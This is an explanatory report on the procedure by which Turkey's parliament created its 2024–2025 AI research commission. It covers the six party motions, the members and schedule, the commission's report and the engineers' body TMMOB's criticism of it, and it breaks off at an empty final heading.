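# How Turkey's Parliament Set Up Its Artificial Intelligence Research Commission

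## How the Turkish parliament sets up a research commission

Turkey's parliamentary research commission on artificial intelligence (AI) was a temporary, cross-party group of deputies who gathered information on AI's benefits, its risks and the legislation it might require. The General Assembly, the full sitting of the 600-seat Grand National Assembly of Türkiye (TBMM), decided to set up the commission on 2 October 2024. The commission last met on 13 May 2025, according to the transcript (TBMM, 2025).

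Parliament's power to create a research commission comes from Article 98 of the Constitution. In the official English text published by the TBMM, the article lists four means by which parliament informs itself and supervises the executive: parliamentary research, general debate, parliamentary investigation and written questions. It defines research as "an examination conducted to obtain information on a specific subject". The list was longer before the constitutional amendments of 2017, after which parliament also removed confidence votes, censure motions and oral questions from its own rules, according to the explanatory text the TBMM printed with that reform. Of the remaining tools, only research and investigations into alleged crimes let a group of deputies call in officials and question them.

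Article 98 leaves the procedure to parliament's Rules of Procedure (İçtüzük), which date from 1973 and have changed many times since. The Turkish text is the TBMM's *Türkiye Büyük Millet Meclisi İçtüzüğü* (1973). Articles 104 and 105 cover research, but they are short and rely on other articles for much of their content.

### Filing a motion and reaching the agenda

Only a party group or at least 20 deputies can submit a research motion. Article 102 sets this requirement for general debates, and Article 104 applies it to research. A party also needs 20 deputies to form a group, so members of smaller parties must seek signatures from outside their party. If a motion is longer than 500 words, its sponsors must attach a summary of no more than 500 words. Neither article requires the subject to be urgent or important.

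The motion goes to the Speaker's office, which immediately adds it to the list of incoming papers. Parliament publishes the list on its website every working day and attaches it to the transcript of the next sitting. The list is the first place to look for the date a motion came in.

Getting a motion from that list to a debate is harder. The General Assembly's agenda has seven parts, and preliminary debates on research are in the sixth, ahead only of bills and other committee business. Items within each part come up in the order the Speaker's office received them. The Assembly ordinarily sits for a total of 20 hours over three days a week, and all seven parts share that time. The Rules of Procedure set no deadline for the preliminary debate on a research motion, and Article 77 voids leftover motions when a new legislative term begins. A motion can therefore wait for most of a five-year term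 and lapse without a vote.

Article 19 provides a way to skip the queue. The Advisory Board, made up of the Speaker and the leaders or deputy leaders of the party groups, can unanimously propose a change to the agenda, and the General Assembly then votes on it without debate. If the board doesn't meet at the first call or can't agree, any group may put its own request, called a group proposal, directly to the General Assembly. A deputy from the proposing group has five minutes to explain it, and each other group has three minutes to reply, for a total of 20 minutes when there are six groups. Deputies then vote by show of hands.

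Passing a group proposal only brings the motion up for debate. The General Assembly votes separately on whether to open the research. Newspaper reports that parliament "rejected" research on a subject can easily leave it unclear which vote failed, since a group proposal may fail before the General Assembly has held any preliminary debate.

### The preliminary debate and the vote

Article 102 allows the party groups to speak, along with the motion's first signatory or another signatory whom the first signatory chooses. The government has no speaking slot of its own. Group speakers have 20 minutes each and individual deputies have ten, unless the General Assembly decides otherwise on the Advisory Board's proposal. Articles 102 to 105 contain no rule on merging motions, but the General Assembly considered six motions together on 2 October 2024.

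Deputies vote on the proposal by show of hands. Under Article 96 of the Constitution, at least 200 deputies, a third of all members, must be present. The proposal passes with a majority of those present, but it needs at least 151 votes. If the count is in doubt, deputies stand up, and if five of them still object, the chamber divides into two groups.

Parliament votes on setting up a research commission by a show of hands. Twenty deputies can request a recorded vote on many other matters, but Article 143 excludes any vote for which the Rules of Procedure prescribe a show of hands. The chair announces "accepted" or "not accepted", and the transcript can show what each group's speaker argued but not how each deputy voted.

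The outcome of such a vote in autumn 2024 depended on how many seats each party held. Six parties had groups. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that parliament planned to seat them by size in the new legislative year, and listed them from smallest to largest as Saadet–Gelecek, İYİ, MHP, DEM, CHP and the governing AK Party. Exact numbers are harder to establish because deputies kept changing parties. *Türkiye Yüzyılı'na Girerken TBMM* (2023), by the think tank SETA, put the AK Party at 268 seats and its ally the MHP at 50 after the May 2023 election. CNN Türk's *TBMM sandalye dağılımı değişti* reported that the AK Party later slipped to 264 and recovered to 266 when two independents joined. A fuller count from a blog, Guclukaya News Center (2025), dates from late February 2025, after several more deputies had moved to the AK Party, but it is close enough to show the balance.

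| Party group | Seats, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| AK Party (Justice and Development Party) | 272 |
| CHP (Republican People's Party) | 133 |
| DEM (Peoples' Equality and Democracy Party) | 57 |
| MHP (Nationalist Movement Party) | 47 |
| İYİ Party | 28 |
| New Path (Saadet, Gelecek and allies) | 24 |

On any of these counts, the AK Party had fewer than the 301 deputies needed for a majority of all seats, but with the MHP it comfortably exceeded that number. The four opposition groups together had 242 deputies in February 2025, fewer than the AK Party alone. Any group could file a motion for a research commission, but an opposition group could win the vote only if the AK Party agreed or stayed away.

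### Size, members and term

Once the General Assembly has voted to open research, a special commission does the work under Article 105. The Speaker proposes how many members it will have, how long it will work and whether it may meet outside Ankara, and the General Assembly decides. In practice, this can happen in the same sitting as the vote to open research. The decision appears in the Official Gazette, the state journal, where readers can check the commission's size and remit.

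Parliament chooses the commission's members later. The Speaker allocates seats to each party group according to its share of all deputies who belong to groups, which leaves out independents and small parties. A group may give up seats it is due. The groups name their candidates, and the General Assembly approves the list by show of hands. The Speaker then convenes the commission to elect a chair, a vice-chair, a spokesperson and a secretary by secret ballot. More than half of the members must be present for this election, and at least a third for later meetings. The commission needs permission from the Bureau of the Assembly, parliament's presiding board, to meet while the General Assembly is sitting.

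None of these steps has a fixed deadline. The groups must submit names within a period that has to be set each time, and Article 105 does not specify how soon after the vote the commission must be formed. In the AI commission's case, parliament voted in October, and the officers were not elected until January.

A commission has only three months to finish its work, plus one final month if it cannot finish in time. Fatih Dönmez, who chaired the AI commission, described this arrangement to its members as "three plus one" in TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), the transcript of their 28 January meeting. Article 105 does not set the day the three months begin, so the founding decision has to. The AI commission's term began when it elected its officers, so the months of waiting before then did not count.

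If the work is still unfinished after the extra month, the General Assembly must hold a debate within 15 days, either on the reasons for the delay or on the commission's findings so far. It may then take no further action or set up a new commission. Article 105 does not provide for a second extension or a penalty for running late.

### What a commission may demand

A research commission can request information from public bodies, examine matters on their premises and call in the people concerned. Article 105 lists these bodies, which include ministries and other state administrations, local government down to village and neighbourhood headmen, universities, the state broadcaster TRT, state-owned enterprises, banks and organisations founded under special laws, professional bodies with public status, and associations working for the public benefit. The commission may also consult any expert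 it thinks suitable.

Article 105's list does not include ordinary private companies. This is a real gap for a commission on AI, since private firms build and sell much of the technology. The commission can invite a company's engineers as experts, but they may not come, and the article gives it no right to the company's documents. The article also sets no penalty if a body on the list refuses a request.

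Research commissions cannot investigate state secrets or commercial secrets. The article does not say who decides whether a document is secret, which leaves the body holding the document in a strong position to withhold it. Past disputes over secrecy have mostly arisen in commissions on political subjects, with fewer in those on economic and social questions. An AI commission would probably have fewer such disputes too, though the exclusion would quickly become a problem for questions about military systems or a company's training data.

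The commission ends its work with a report, which the General Assembly discusses in a general debate. The Assembly does not vote to adopt the report's recommendations, and the report binds neither the government nor parliament. Article 35 bars commissions from proposing laws, and under Article 88 of the Constitution only deputies can introduce bills. A deputy who wants a recommendation to become law has to turn it into a bill, sign it and send it through a standing committee like any other bill.

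Article 104 requires the General Assembly to debate a commission's report but sets no deadline, so a finished report may wait on the same crowded agenda as the motion that led to it. A Turkish thesis on these reports, *Meclis araştırması ve görüşülen meclis araştırma komisyonu raporlarının hukuk devleti ilkesi bakımından*, argues that they get their meaning from debate in the General Assembly. This may undervalue a report that ministries and lawyers read on their own, but it is right about parliament, because without the debate, deputies outside the commission never have to take a position on its findings.

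### Research and investigation

*Araştırma* (research) and *soruşturma* (investigation) are separate parliamentary procedures with little in common. In the TBMM's official English Rules of Procedure, the first is "parliamentary inquiry" and the second is "parliamentary investigation". The law firm Moroğlu Arseven, in its English summary of the AI decision, mistakenly called the research commission a "Parliamentary Investigation Commission", though the summary cites Articles 104 and 105, which cover research. Articles 107 to 114 cover investigations.

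| | Research | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any specific subject | Alleged crimes by the president, vice-presidents or ministers |
| Who may request it | A party group or 20 deputies | A majority of all members (301) |
| Vote to open it | Show of hands, majority of those present | Secret ballot, three-fifths of all members (360) |
| Commission | Size set case by case, groups nominate | 15 members, drawn by lot from the parties' nominees |
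| Meetings | Open to all deputies | Confidential |
| Time | Three months plus one | Two months plus one |
| Strongest outcome | A report and a general debate | Trial before the Supreme Criminal Tribunal, by vote of two-thirds of all members (400) |

An investigation commission can also demand documents from private institutions, seize what it needs and hear witnesses. The AI commission had none of these powers and was not examining accusations against anyone.

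### Turkish AI policy before October 2024

The executive had been making AI policy for three years by the time parliament voted. Its main document was the National AI Strategy for 2021–2025. According to the TBMM transcript, Mehmet Ali Çelebi, a deputy for İzmir, went through the strategy at the commission's meeting of 28 January 2025. He counted six strategic priorities, 24 aims and 119 measures. The priorities are training specialists, supporting research, improving data and infrastructure, making rules to ease social and economic adjustment, cooperating internationally and changing the workforce. The targets included a contribution of 5 percent to gross domestic product. Çelebi wanted the commission to ask how much of this the government had achieved.

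A steering board chaired by the vice-president of the republic oversees the strategy. The Presidential Digital Transformation Office and the Ministry of Industry and Technology act as its secretariat. An advisory group works under the board, as do working groups on subjects such as data governance and AI law and ethics. Çelebi advised the commission to draw its witnesses from these groups and build on their work.

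On 24 July 2024 the government added an action plan for 2024–2025 to its national AI strategy. The industry network TRAI's *2024 Faaliyet Raporu* (2025) presents the plan as an update meant to bring generative AI, which produces text and images, into the strategy. AGORA's *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)* (2024) is an English translation. The plan assigns each action to an institution. The actions include a Turkish large language model, a committee on technical and ethical standards for generative models developed in Turkey, and a guide to the legal assessment of AI applications, for which the Ministry of Justice is responsible.

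Action 4.1, the most relevant to the commission, provides for national regulations, in line with international norms, on developing, using and selling AI systems. The Ministry of Industry and Technology, the Ministry of Trade and the Digital Transformation Office are responsible for it. The executive had therefore given itself much the same task ten weeks before the General Assembly asked a commission to look into a legal framework for AI.

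Parliament had also had a deputy's bill before it since 24 June 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Law (number 2/2234). According to a summary by the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert, *Introduced Artificial Intelligence Law including artificial intelligence authority governance*, supervisory authorities would check high-risk systems for conformity, request information from operators and impose fines. The fines would be up to 35 million lira or 7 percent of annual turnover for deploying a prohibited system, 15 million lira or 3 percent for other breaches of an operator's duties, and 7.5 million lira or 1.5 percent for false information.

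The bill had not become law when the commission began work. In a February 2025 analysis for SETA, *Türkiye'nin Yapay Zeka Hukuku*, Ergül (2025) argued that Turkey still needed a comprehensive AI law and set out principles for drafting one.

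## The six motions and what each asked for

All six party groups had filed their own motions on AI before the General Assembly debated the subject on 2 October 2024. DEM and the CHP, both in opposition, filed first. The governing AK Party and its ally the MHP then filed almost identical motions, and two smaller opposition groups, Saadet and İYİ, filed last. The TBMM transcript of the sitting gives each motion's number, sponsors and aim, and its annex contains the full texts.

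| Motion | Sponsors | Filed | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/235 | Ceylan Akça Cupolo and 20 other deputies (DEM) | June 2023 or later | Identify the risks of AI, define people's digital rights and create the necessary legal basis |
| 10/837 | Yunus Emre and 20 others (CHP) | After 10/235 | Follow AI and other new technology and develop proposals that help employment |
| 10/1601 | Fatih Dönmez and 96 others (AK Party) | 2023–24 legislative year | Decide on steps to gain from AI and on a legal basis, identify its risks to society and take measures |
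| 10/1602 | MHP group | After 10/1601 | The same, in almost the same words |
| 10/1800 | Saadet group | Before 10/1801 | Set goals for AI, create a legal basis and speed up projects |
| 10/1801 | İYİ group | 2 October 2024 | Decide on strategic steps and make the use of AI effective and safe |

The transcript gives an exact filing date only for the İYİ motion, because it was among that day's incoming papers. The filing dates of the other five are in the lists for earlier days. The motions' numbers show the order of filing, and Dönmez told the chamber which legislative year his party had filed its motion in.

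### Signatures or a party group

Three of the six motions were filed by gathering enough signatures. Akça Cupolo and Emre each had 21, including their own, one more than the minimum, and Dönmez had 97. Party groups' deputy chairs signed the other three: Erkan Akçay and Filiz Kılıç for the MHP, İsa Mesih Şahin for Saadet, and Mehmet Satuk Buğra Kavuncu for İYİ.

DEM, the CHP and the AK Party had groups too, so their deputies did not need to collect signatures. Collecting them puts a named deputy at the head of the motion and gives the signatories their own ten minutes in the debate. Nobody used that time on 2 October; Akça Cupolo and Dönmez spoke in their groups' time, and Emre did not speak.

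The signatures on the AK Party's motion fit Dönmez's account of its origin. He said that he and some fellow deputies had discussed the idea the year before, decided that a commission would be useful and taken it to the party group's leaders, who backed it. If all 97 signatories belonged to the AK Party, they made up more than a third of its deputies.

### The two early opposition motions

DEM's motion was the only one of the six to name digital rights in its aim. Akça Cupolo gave the example of EBA, the education ministry's online platform for lessons during the pandemic. She said it had access to children's ages, locations and login times, and that the small print allowed it to pass the data to third parties. She wanted civil society and politicians to help oversee AI, and opposed both banning it outright and letting companies supervise themselves. She also opposed a regulator modelled on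 RTÜK, the broadcasting authority, which she accused of serving its chairman.

The motion from Emre and his CHP co-signatories covered technological change in general, with AI as the main example, but its only purpose was to find proposals that would help employment. No other motion mentioned jobs in its stated aim. The party's speakers returned to the subject in October. Hasan Öztürk cited a forecast that models like ChatGPT would affect 19 percent of the world's occupations by 2030 and that half of those would disappear, and Ednan Arslan called for training and alternative work for people who lose their jobs to automation. By then the CHP was asking for much more than Emre's motion had, including stronger data protection and a permanent parliamentary committee on digital technology.

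### A motion drafted with AI

Akça Cupolo told the chamber that her advisers had written motion 10/235 by prompting an AI system, which she did not name. She mentioned this after remarking that most of the speeches so far sounded as though AI had written them. She said her advisers had asked the system what risks and problems it posed and how people should deal with it, explained parliament's Rules of Procedure to it, and given it a length limit.

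The system produced about two pages. According to Akça Cupolo, the text included warnings that AI could deepen social prejudice, reinforce discrimination in criminal justice, enable cyberattacks and speed up an arms build-up. Other warnings concerned political manipulation and echo chambers, in which an algorithm shows people only opinions they already share.

She said the limit was 500 characters, but the rule counts words. She probably misspoke, since two pages could not fit into 500 characters. She also did not say how much the advisers changed the text before 21 deputies signed it. They chose the subject and asked the questions, and comparing the annexed motion with her description would show only whether it contains the same warnings.

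Another opposition deputy had already tried something similar with a parliamentary question. On 14 June 2023, Burak Dalgın of the DEVA Party used ChatGPT to write and then submitted a question to the industry and technology minister about the government's AI policies. He announced this on social media. Duvar English's *Turkish opposition MP submits parliamentary motion prepared by ChatGPT* calls it a motion, but it was a question, which cannot lead to a research commission.

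Whether a research motion is validly filed depends on who signs it, so Akça Cupolo's disclosure did not affect her motion's validity. Nobody who spoke after her in the debate challenged the motion because of the disclosure. Dönmez later read out a speech that an AI program had written for him.

### The AK Party and MHP pair

Motions 10/1601 and 10/1602 have the same stated aims, covering the steps to be taken to benefit from AI, its legal basis, and the measures needed against its risks to society. Their wording differs only in that the AK Party's motion has *tespit edilerek* ("by identifying") where the MHP's has *tespit edilmesi ve* ("identifying and"), which does not change the meaning.

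The two motions have consecutive numbers and almost the same wording, so they are very unlikely to have been written independently. One party probably worked from the other's text, or both worked from a shared draft. However, the aims are only one sentence each, and the reasons the two parties gave in the full motions could still differ.

The MHP could have spoken and voted without a motion of its own, but filing one made it one of the sponsors. Its speaker, Levent Uysal, called for AI rules to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but he spent much of his speech on illegal online gambling and asked parliament to set up a research commission on that too.

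Büşra Paker, who spoke for the AK Party after Dönmez, described one of the motions in more detail without saying which. Its sponsors wanted experts to consider how to manage AI in a sustainable and inclusive way, with attention to data privacy, fairness in algorithms, changes in the workforce and education. They also wanted to identify areas for action. Her description is more specific than any of the six stated aims, so the annex is a better source for what the sponsors had in mind than the one-sentence versions.

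### The two late motions

Saadet's motion put the most emphasis on industrial progress. The party asked for national goals, a legal basis, and work to speed up AI projects. Mustafa Kaya, speaking for the group, argued that Turkey had missed the Industrial Revolution and must not miss this change too. He said the country imported 95 percent of the chips it needed and had fallen far short of an official target to spend 2 percent of its gross domestic product on research and development by 2010. His colleague Sema Silkin Ün focused more on ethics and asked who would be responsible for an AI system's mistakes.

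İYİ asked for strategic steps and for the effective and safe use of AI. Its stated aim did not include legislation, although Ayyüce Türkeş Taş, the group's first speaker, called AI legislation the most important part of the work for parliament. She compared the rules of the European Union, the United States, China and Russia at some length. Mehmet Mustafa Gürban, who spoke after her, kept closer to the motion and asked for a comprehensive national strategy.

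İYİ filed its motion on the day of the debate, and Saadet's motion has the number just before it. Both groups most likely knew the debate was coming and wanted to be among its sponsors. As a small but lasting result, the commission's heading in the TBMM transcript of 28 January 2025 lists all six motion numbers without distinguishing the oldest motion from İYİ's.

### How long the opposition had waited

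The current legislative term began in June 2023, so DEM's motion waited at most 16 months for its debate. Going by the motions' numbers, deputies and groups filed 1,365 other research motions between DEM's and the AK Party's, and 763 between the CHP's and the AK Party's.

The filing dates can be roughly estimated from the motion numbers, which restart each term and had reached 1,801 by 2 October 2024. If motions were filed at an even pace, DEM filed in about August 2023, the CHP in about January 2024 and the AK Party in about August 2024, around a year after DEM and seven months after the CHP. The pace was not even, because parliament goes into recess in summer, so any of these dates could be off by some months. The incoming-papers lists would show the actual dates.

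The AK Party's own motion also had to wait. Dönmez said his party had filed it in the previous legislative year, but parliament had been too busy to take it up. In the same sitting, Selçuk Özdağ of Saadet complained that parliament's workload was poorly planned. By his count, it had passed 70 laws in 13 months. Fifty were international agreements, and eight of the other 20 had passed in July.

### The run-up in summer 2024

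Meanwhile, AI policy was developing outside the chamber. The AI bill reached parliament in June 2024, and the government's action plan followed in July. Dönmez also noted that the European Union had passed its own AI rules that summer. Paker noted that President Erdoğan had told the United Nations in late September that all nations should benefit equally from advanced technology, including AI. She added that Turkey's National Security Council had covered AI in the seventh point of its latest statement.

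Akça Cupolo suspected that most deputies had started to think about AI because of Israel's attacks on Hezbollah through pagers and radios. She said they should have worried much earlier about what companies such as Meta did with people's data. She compared parliament to the Seven Sleepers, who in the legend wake in a cave to find that the world has changed.

These events help explain why a debate on AI suited the opening of the new legislative year. They do not explain why the AK Party filed its motion, which predates the September events. According to Dönmez, his colleagues' discussions had begun the year before. They may have started at about the same time as DEM filed, if he meant the calendar year 2023, or months later, if he meant the previous legislative year.

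### Who started the process

DEM was the first party to ask for a commission. On 2 October the AK Party used a group proposal to have all six motions debated together, listing its own first. DEM, the CHP, Saadet and İYİ also had group proposals that day, but two were about the murder of a girl, Narin Güran, and the others were about education and child protection. They had little reason to use their own proposals on AI when the AK Party was already bringing it forward.

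The opposition may well have remained interested in the meantime. DEM and the CHP could have used group proposals to request a debate on their AI motions in the previous legislative year, and that year's transcripts would show whether they did. They had little chance of winning such a vote against the AK Party. Osman Cengiz Çandar of DEM told the chamber that parties other than the AK Party had introduced 2,274 bills over the past year and that none had reached a committee's agenda. Bills follow a different procedure from research motions, but the same majority decides what parliament takes up.

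It is less clear whether Dönmez and his colleagues got the idea from the two earlier motions. They could have read both in the incoming papers, but Dönmez mentioned neither when he explained how his party's motion came about, and he thanked the other groups for supporting "our proposal". The similar wording is also weak evidence, because almost any deputy in 2024 would have asked an AI commission for a legal basis and a study of risks.

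The name parliament gave the commission draws on more than one motion. Moroğlu Arseven's English version begins with "the steps to be taken regarding the gains of artificial intelligence", which follows the AK Party and MHP motions. But in the Turkish, the commission is to create (*oluşturulması*) a legal basis. DEM and Saadet had used that verb, while the AK Party and the MHP had asked only to determine a legal basis. The name omits digital rights and employment, the most distinctive subjects in the two oldest motions.

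## The commission's mandate, members and term

The vote of 2 October 2024 became Decision 1426, published in issue 32683 of the Official Gazette on 5 October. According to Moroğlu Arseven's *The Decision On The Establishment Of A Parliamentary Investigation Commission* (2024), the General Assembly gave the commission 22 members and a term of three months, starting when it elected its chair, vice-chair, spokesperson and secretary. The commission could meet outside Ankara when necessary.

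The decision also gives the commission three purposes, which together form its name in the TBMM transcripts. The first is to determine the steps to be taken towards the gains of AI (*Yapay Zekânın Kazanımlarına Yönelik Atılacak Adımların Belirlenmesi*). The second is to create the legal infrastructure in this field (*Bu Alanda Hukuki Altyapının Oluşturulması*). The third is to determine measures to prevent the risks of using AI (*Yapay Zekâ Kullanımının Barındırdığı Risklerin Önlenmesine İlişkin Tedbirlerin Belirlenmesi*). The commission's chair shortened the name to the AI Research Commission.

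Parliament often combines several research motions to set up one commission. In 2025 the General Assembly accepted 21 motions and set up four commissions from them, according to parliament's yearbook of legislative data, *Yasama Bülteni* (TBMM, 2026). Another 1,320 motions from 2025 were still on the agenda at the end of the year.

### What the mandate covered

The mandate does not limit the commission to particular industries, technologies or kinds of risk, so its members could take up almost any subject but had to choose what to leave out.

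The mandate included creating a legal infrastructure, which the commission could not do itself because research commissions cannot propose laws. On 3 February 2025, during a visit to the state research council TÜBİTAK, the commission's chair, Fatih Dönmez, said it would take on this task if Turkey needed legal regulation, according to the TBMM transcript. Two weeks later, in Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's AI research commission eyes unveiling 'vision document'* (2025), he said members were asking the invited experts whether such regulation was needed. He warned that regulating early could hold technology back and that regulating too late could cause problems.

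This was closer to the AK Party and MHP motions than to those of DEM and Saadet. It was also a sensible reading of the mandate, since a research commission can decide whether a law is needed.

The commission's name does not mention employment or digital rights, but the commission could still consider them as benefits or risks of AI. Its schedule determined how much attention they got. Dönmez went through the schedule at the last meeting, on 13 May 2025, and the full list is in the TBMM transcript.

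| Meeting | Date in 2025 | Subject | Main speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 January | Schedule and choice of experts | Members |
| 2 | 4 February | Strategy and uses of AI | Presidential Digital Transformation Office |
| 3 | 11 February | Data security, deepfakes | Telecoms and data protection authorities |
| 4 | 18 February | The AI sector | Three associations |
| 5 | 25 February | Health | Health ministry, an academic, a company |
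| 6 | 11 March | Ethics | Three experts, two of them by video link |
| 7 | 18 March | Economy and digital finance | Finance ministry, outside experts |
| 8 | 25 March | Education | Education ministry, a company, academics, a school student |
| 9 | 8 April | Law | Justice ministry, an academic, a legal technology company |
| 10 | 15 April | AI ventures and foreign examples | Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC |
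| 11 | 22 April | Agriculture and employment | Agriculture ministry, statistics institute, state employment agency, an academic |
| 12 | 30 April | Media, culture and art | Directorate of Communications, Anadolu Agency, a company, an academic |
| 13 | 13 May | Contents of the report | Members |

The CHP's motion was solely about employment, which the commission covered in one meeting along with farming and forest fires. That meeting took place in the month added to the commission's original three-month term. Law had one meeting of its own, although Dönmez said it had often come up in others.

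The commission devoted no meeting to digital rights, which DEM had named in its motion. The data protection authority's visit and the ethics meeting came closest. DEM deputy Sevilay Çelenk returned to the subject on 13 May and wanted the report to call for a legal duty of transparency about algorithms, human oversight of automated decisions and a constitutional guarantee for personal data. She also said the commission could have heard Yaman Akdeniz of the Freedom of Expression Association on AI and free speech.

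### Members and officers

Decision 1426 set the number of members, and the seats had to be divided among the party groups in proportion to their size. Based on the seat counts of February 2025, this would give the AK Party 11 members, the CHP five, DEM and the MHP two each, and İYİ and New Path one each. These figures are calculated, and the actual shares may differ if a group gave up a seat. The General Assembly's decision electing the members would confirm the actual shares.

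In the October debate, the CHP had asked for equal representation, which, taken literally, would have given each of the six groups three or four seats. The four opposition groups would then have held at least 14 of the 22 seats instead of about nine, though the CHP itself would have lost one or two. The Rules of Procedure allowed this only if the larger groups gave up seats voluntarily.

The governing parties took all four offices:

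| Office | Member | Constituency | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Fatih Dönmez | Eskişehir | AK Party |
| Vice-chair | Jülide Sarıeroğlu | Ankara | AK Party |
| Spokesperson | Büşra Paker | İstanbul | AK Party |
| Secretary | Levent Uysal | Mersin | MHP |

Dönmez is a former energy minister and Sarıeroğlu a former labour minister. Dönmez, Paker and Uysal had all spoken for their parties in the October debate. DEM and the CHP, which had filed the two oldest motions, received no office. The AK Party and the MHP held roughly 13 of the 22 votes, enough to fill every post without their support.

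The majority's effect on the commission's work is less clear. Çelenk said that her party had largely stopped suggesting experts because commissions usually rejected them. She was describing parliamentary commissions in general, and added that her party might deserve some criticism for giving up.

At least one opposition suggestion succeeded. At the meeting of 28 January, Utku Çakırözer of the CHP proposed Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Lütfiye Selva Çam of the AK Party supported the proposal, and Hickok addressed the commission from Tokyo on 11 March. Çakırözer also objected when Uysal offered help from a team he had formed at İstanbul Nişantaşı University. He argued that the commission should not give such work to part of one university, and suggested a panel from several institutions if academics were to help.

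### From the vote to the first meeting

The commission elected its officers on 14 January 2025, 104 days after the vote that created it. The wait was longer than the three months it then had to do its work. The rules set no deadline for naming and approving the members. The annual budget takes up much of the Assembly's time in December and may have added to the delay, but it does not explain why the groups did not finish in October or November.

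On 14 January members also decided to ask the Bureau of the Assembly for permission to meet while the General Assembly was sitting. Dönmez reported back on 28 January that deputies attending the commission would count as present in the chamber, according to the TBMM transcript. The permission mattered because twelve of the 13 numbered meetings took place on a Tuesday, one of the Assembly's regular sitting days, usually starting at about half past three.

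The 28 January meeting is number one in the official transcripts, although the members had already met on 14 January to elect officers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament's AI commission holds inaugural meeting* calls the 14 January session the "first meeting", as did Dönmez. Including that session brings the total to 14 meetings instead of 13.

### Why sources give two founding years

Sources differ on whether parliament founded the commission in 2024 or 2025. A Turkish parliamentarian gave the year as 2024 in a speech published by the IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments. The law firm Gün + Partners writes in *Works on Artificial Intelligence in Türkiye* that the commission was "officially established on January 14, 2025". Newspapers called it "newly established" in January and February 2025.

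The commission's founding is better dated to 2 October 2024 than to 14 January 2025, when it began work. By 5 October 2024 it had a legal basis, a purpose, a size and a set length of term. The election in January changed none of these, but it started the term and gave the commission people to run it.

Sources also differ by a day on the commission's end date. Gün + Partners use the date of the last meeting, 13 May 2025, but Dönmez told members at that meeting that their term would formally end the next day.

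### Three months plus one

The original term ran from 14 January to 14 April 2025. Dönmez was already counting on the extra month at the 28 January meeting, when he told members they had used two weeks of about four months.

Hasan Öztürk, a CHP deputy and computer engineer, doubted that the remaining three and a half months would be enough. He said AI had too many sides, and members first needed to learn what it was and what Turkish institutions had already done. Çam agreed that the field was very wide and the time very short. She wanted the commission to settle its topics before choosing its experts, and most later meetings had a theme.

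At its ninth meeting, on 8 April, the commission formally approved a one-month extension from 14 April by unanimous vote, according to the TBMM transcript. Dönmez told members that the commission would not finish within three months. He explained that it had to make this decision itself before sending a request to the Speaker's office for the General Assembly.

The Assembly evidently agreed, since the commission kept meeting and Dönmez gave 14 May as the end of its term. The Assembly's transcripts from April would show when it dealt with the request.

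With the extra month, the commission held four more numbered meetings and visited a university and the carmaker TOGG. It also held a national summit in early May, where party representatives set out their views on AI in the first of five panels. Dönmez said the hall, which held about 370 people, was full. He found more agreement among the parties than he had expected, and hoped the report would reflect it.

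### A report after the deadline

On 13 May, academics and experts working for the commission were still writing the report. Dönmez showed members a single slide with the planned chapters: an overview of AI technology, its gains, its risks, the legal framework, and conclusions with recommendations. The middle three chapters match the three parts of the mandate. Members could add their views that afternoon or send them in writing, even after the term had ended.

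Çelenk asked that members see the draft and have a few days to comment. An outline on a slide gave them little to respond to, particularly as the commission had no further meetings planned.

This had been the plan since at least February, when Dönmez said in the Daily Sabah interview that the hearings would end by mid-May and the report would follow within a few months. He was treating the four months as a limit on the commission's meetings, not on the time for writing its report.

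On a stricter reading of Article 105, a commission's work includes its report, so this one had not finished by 14 May 2025 and the General Assembly should have held a debate within 15 days, by 29 May. Dönmez's reading lets a commission hear people until the end of its term without rushing its report, but it also means the four-month limit does not guarantee parliament a report by any particular date.

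The draft eventually reached 860 pages, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's parliamentary commission calls for new AI laws to lead globally*. The article is undated, but the report must have been circulating by 1 April 2026, when an engineers' organisation published comments on its numbered recommendations. The commission therefore completed it within ten and a half months after its term ended. Parliament's incoming papers would give the date the Speaker's office received it, and the General Assembly's transcripts would show whether a debate followed. Dönmez mentioned no debate in his September 2026 public statement on the report, as reported by Anadolu Ajansı.

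### How the report answered the mandate

Hürriyet Daily News reports that the commission recommended an AI law written for Turkey's own social, economic and security needs instead of one copied from abroad. The law would ban AI systems that manipulate people's will or push them into actions they would not otherwise take. The commission also wanted a national AI authority and a permanent parliamentary commission on advanced technology and innovation.

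The permanent commission resembles the standing committee on digital technology that CHP speakers called for in October 2024. Unlike the temporary commission, it could follow up on its recommendations without waiting for another motion and vote.

TMMOB (2026), the umbrella organisation of Turkey's engineers' and architects' chambers, pointed out that the report does not say what powers the proposed authority would have over other institutions. In October, Ceylan Akça Cupolo of DEM had opposed an AI regulator modelled on the broadcasting authority. Her concern remains open because the recommendation to create an authority does not settle who would appoint its members or what it could order.

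### TMMOB's criticism

TMMOB's main objection was that the report judges AI mostly by economic growth, competitiveness and administrative efficiency, and treats the effects on work as secondary. The organisation expects AI to reduce the number of people needed for the same work, push down wages and spread insecure jobs, and it wanted policy to start from protecting employment and working conditions. It also found no rules in the report covering the people who label the data used to train AI systems.

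This fits the commission's schedule, which allotted half a meeting to employment. It also fits the mandate, since parliament put AI's gains first in the commission's name and left jobs out. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the report does cover other risks, including patients' and students' privacy, cybersecurity in health care and the use of AI by terrorist organisations. TMMOB's complaint is therefore mainly about priorities.

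TMMOB said the commission's report does not assess how far Turkey had met the targets of its 2021–2025 AI strategy. At the commission's first numbered meeting, Mehmet Ali Çelebi had asked it to find this out. If TMMOB is right, the commission recommended new goals without establishing how far the earlier ones had been met. TMMOB also asked what data supported the report's estimate that generative AI could add 2 to 2.5 trillion lira a year to the economy within a decade.

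TMMOB counted about 100 recommendations in the report, many of them repetitive, and suspected that the writers were aiming for a round number. It preferred a few measurable goals, and one institution with several departments instead of many new bodies.

The organisation had its own interest in the outcome, because it wanted the future AI law to give it and its chambers the power to set standards for AI products, approve them and act as an independent auditor. This interest explains why the organisation cared so much about the powers of a rival authority, but it doesn't weaken the organisation's criticism of the missing data.

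### From recommendations to policy

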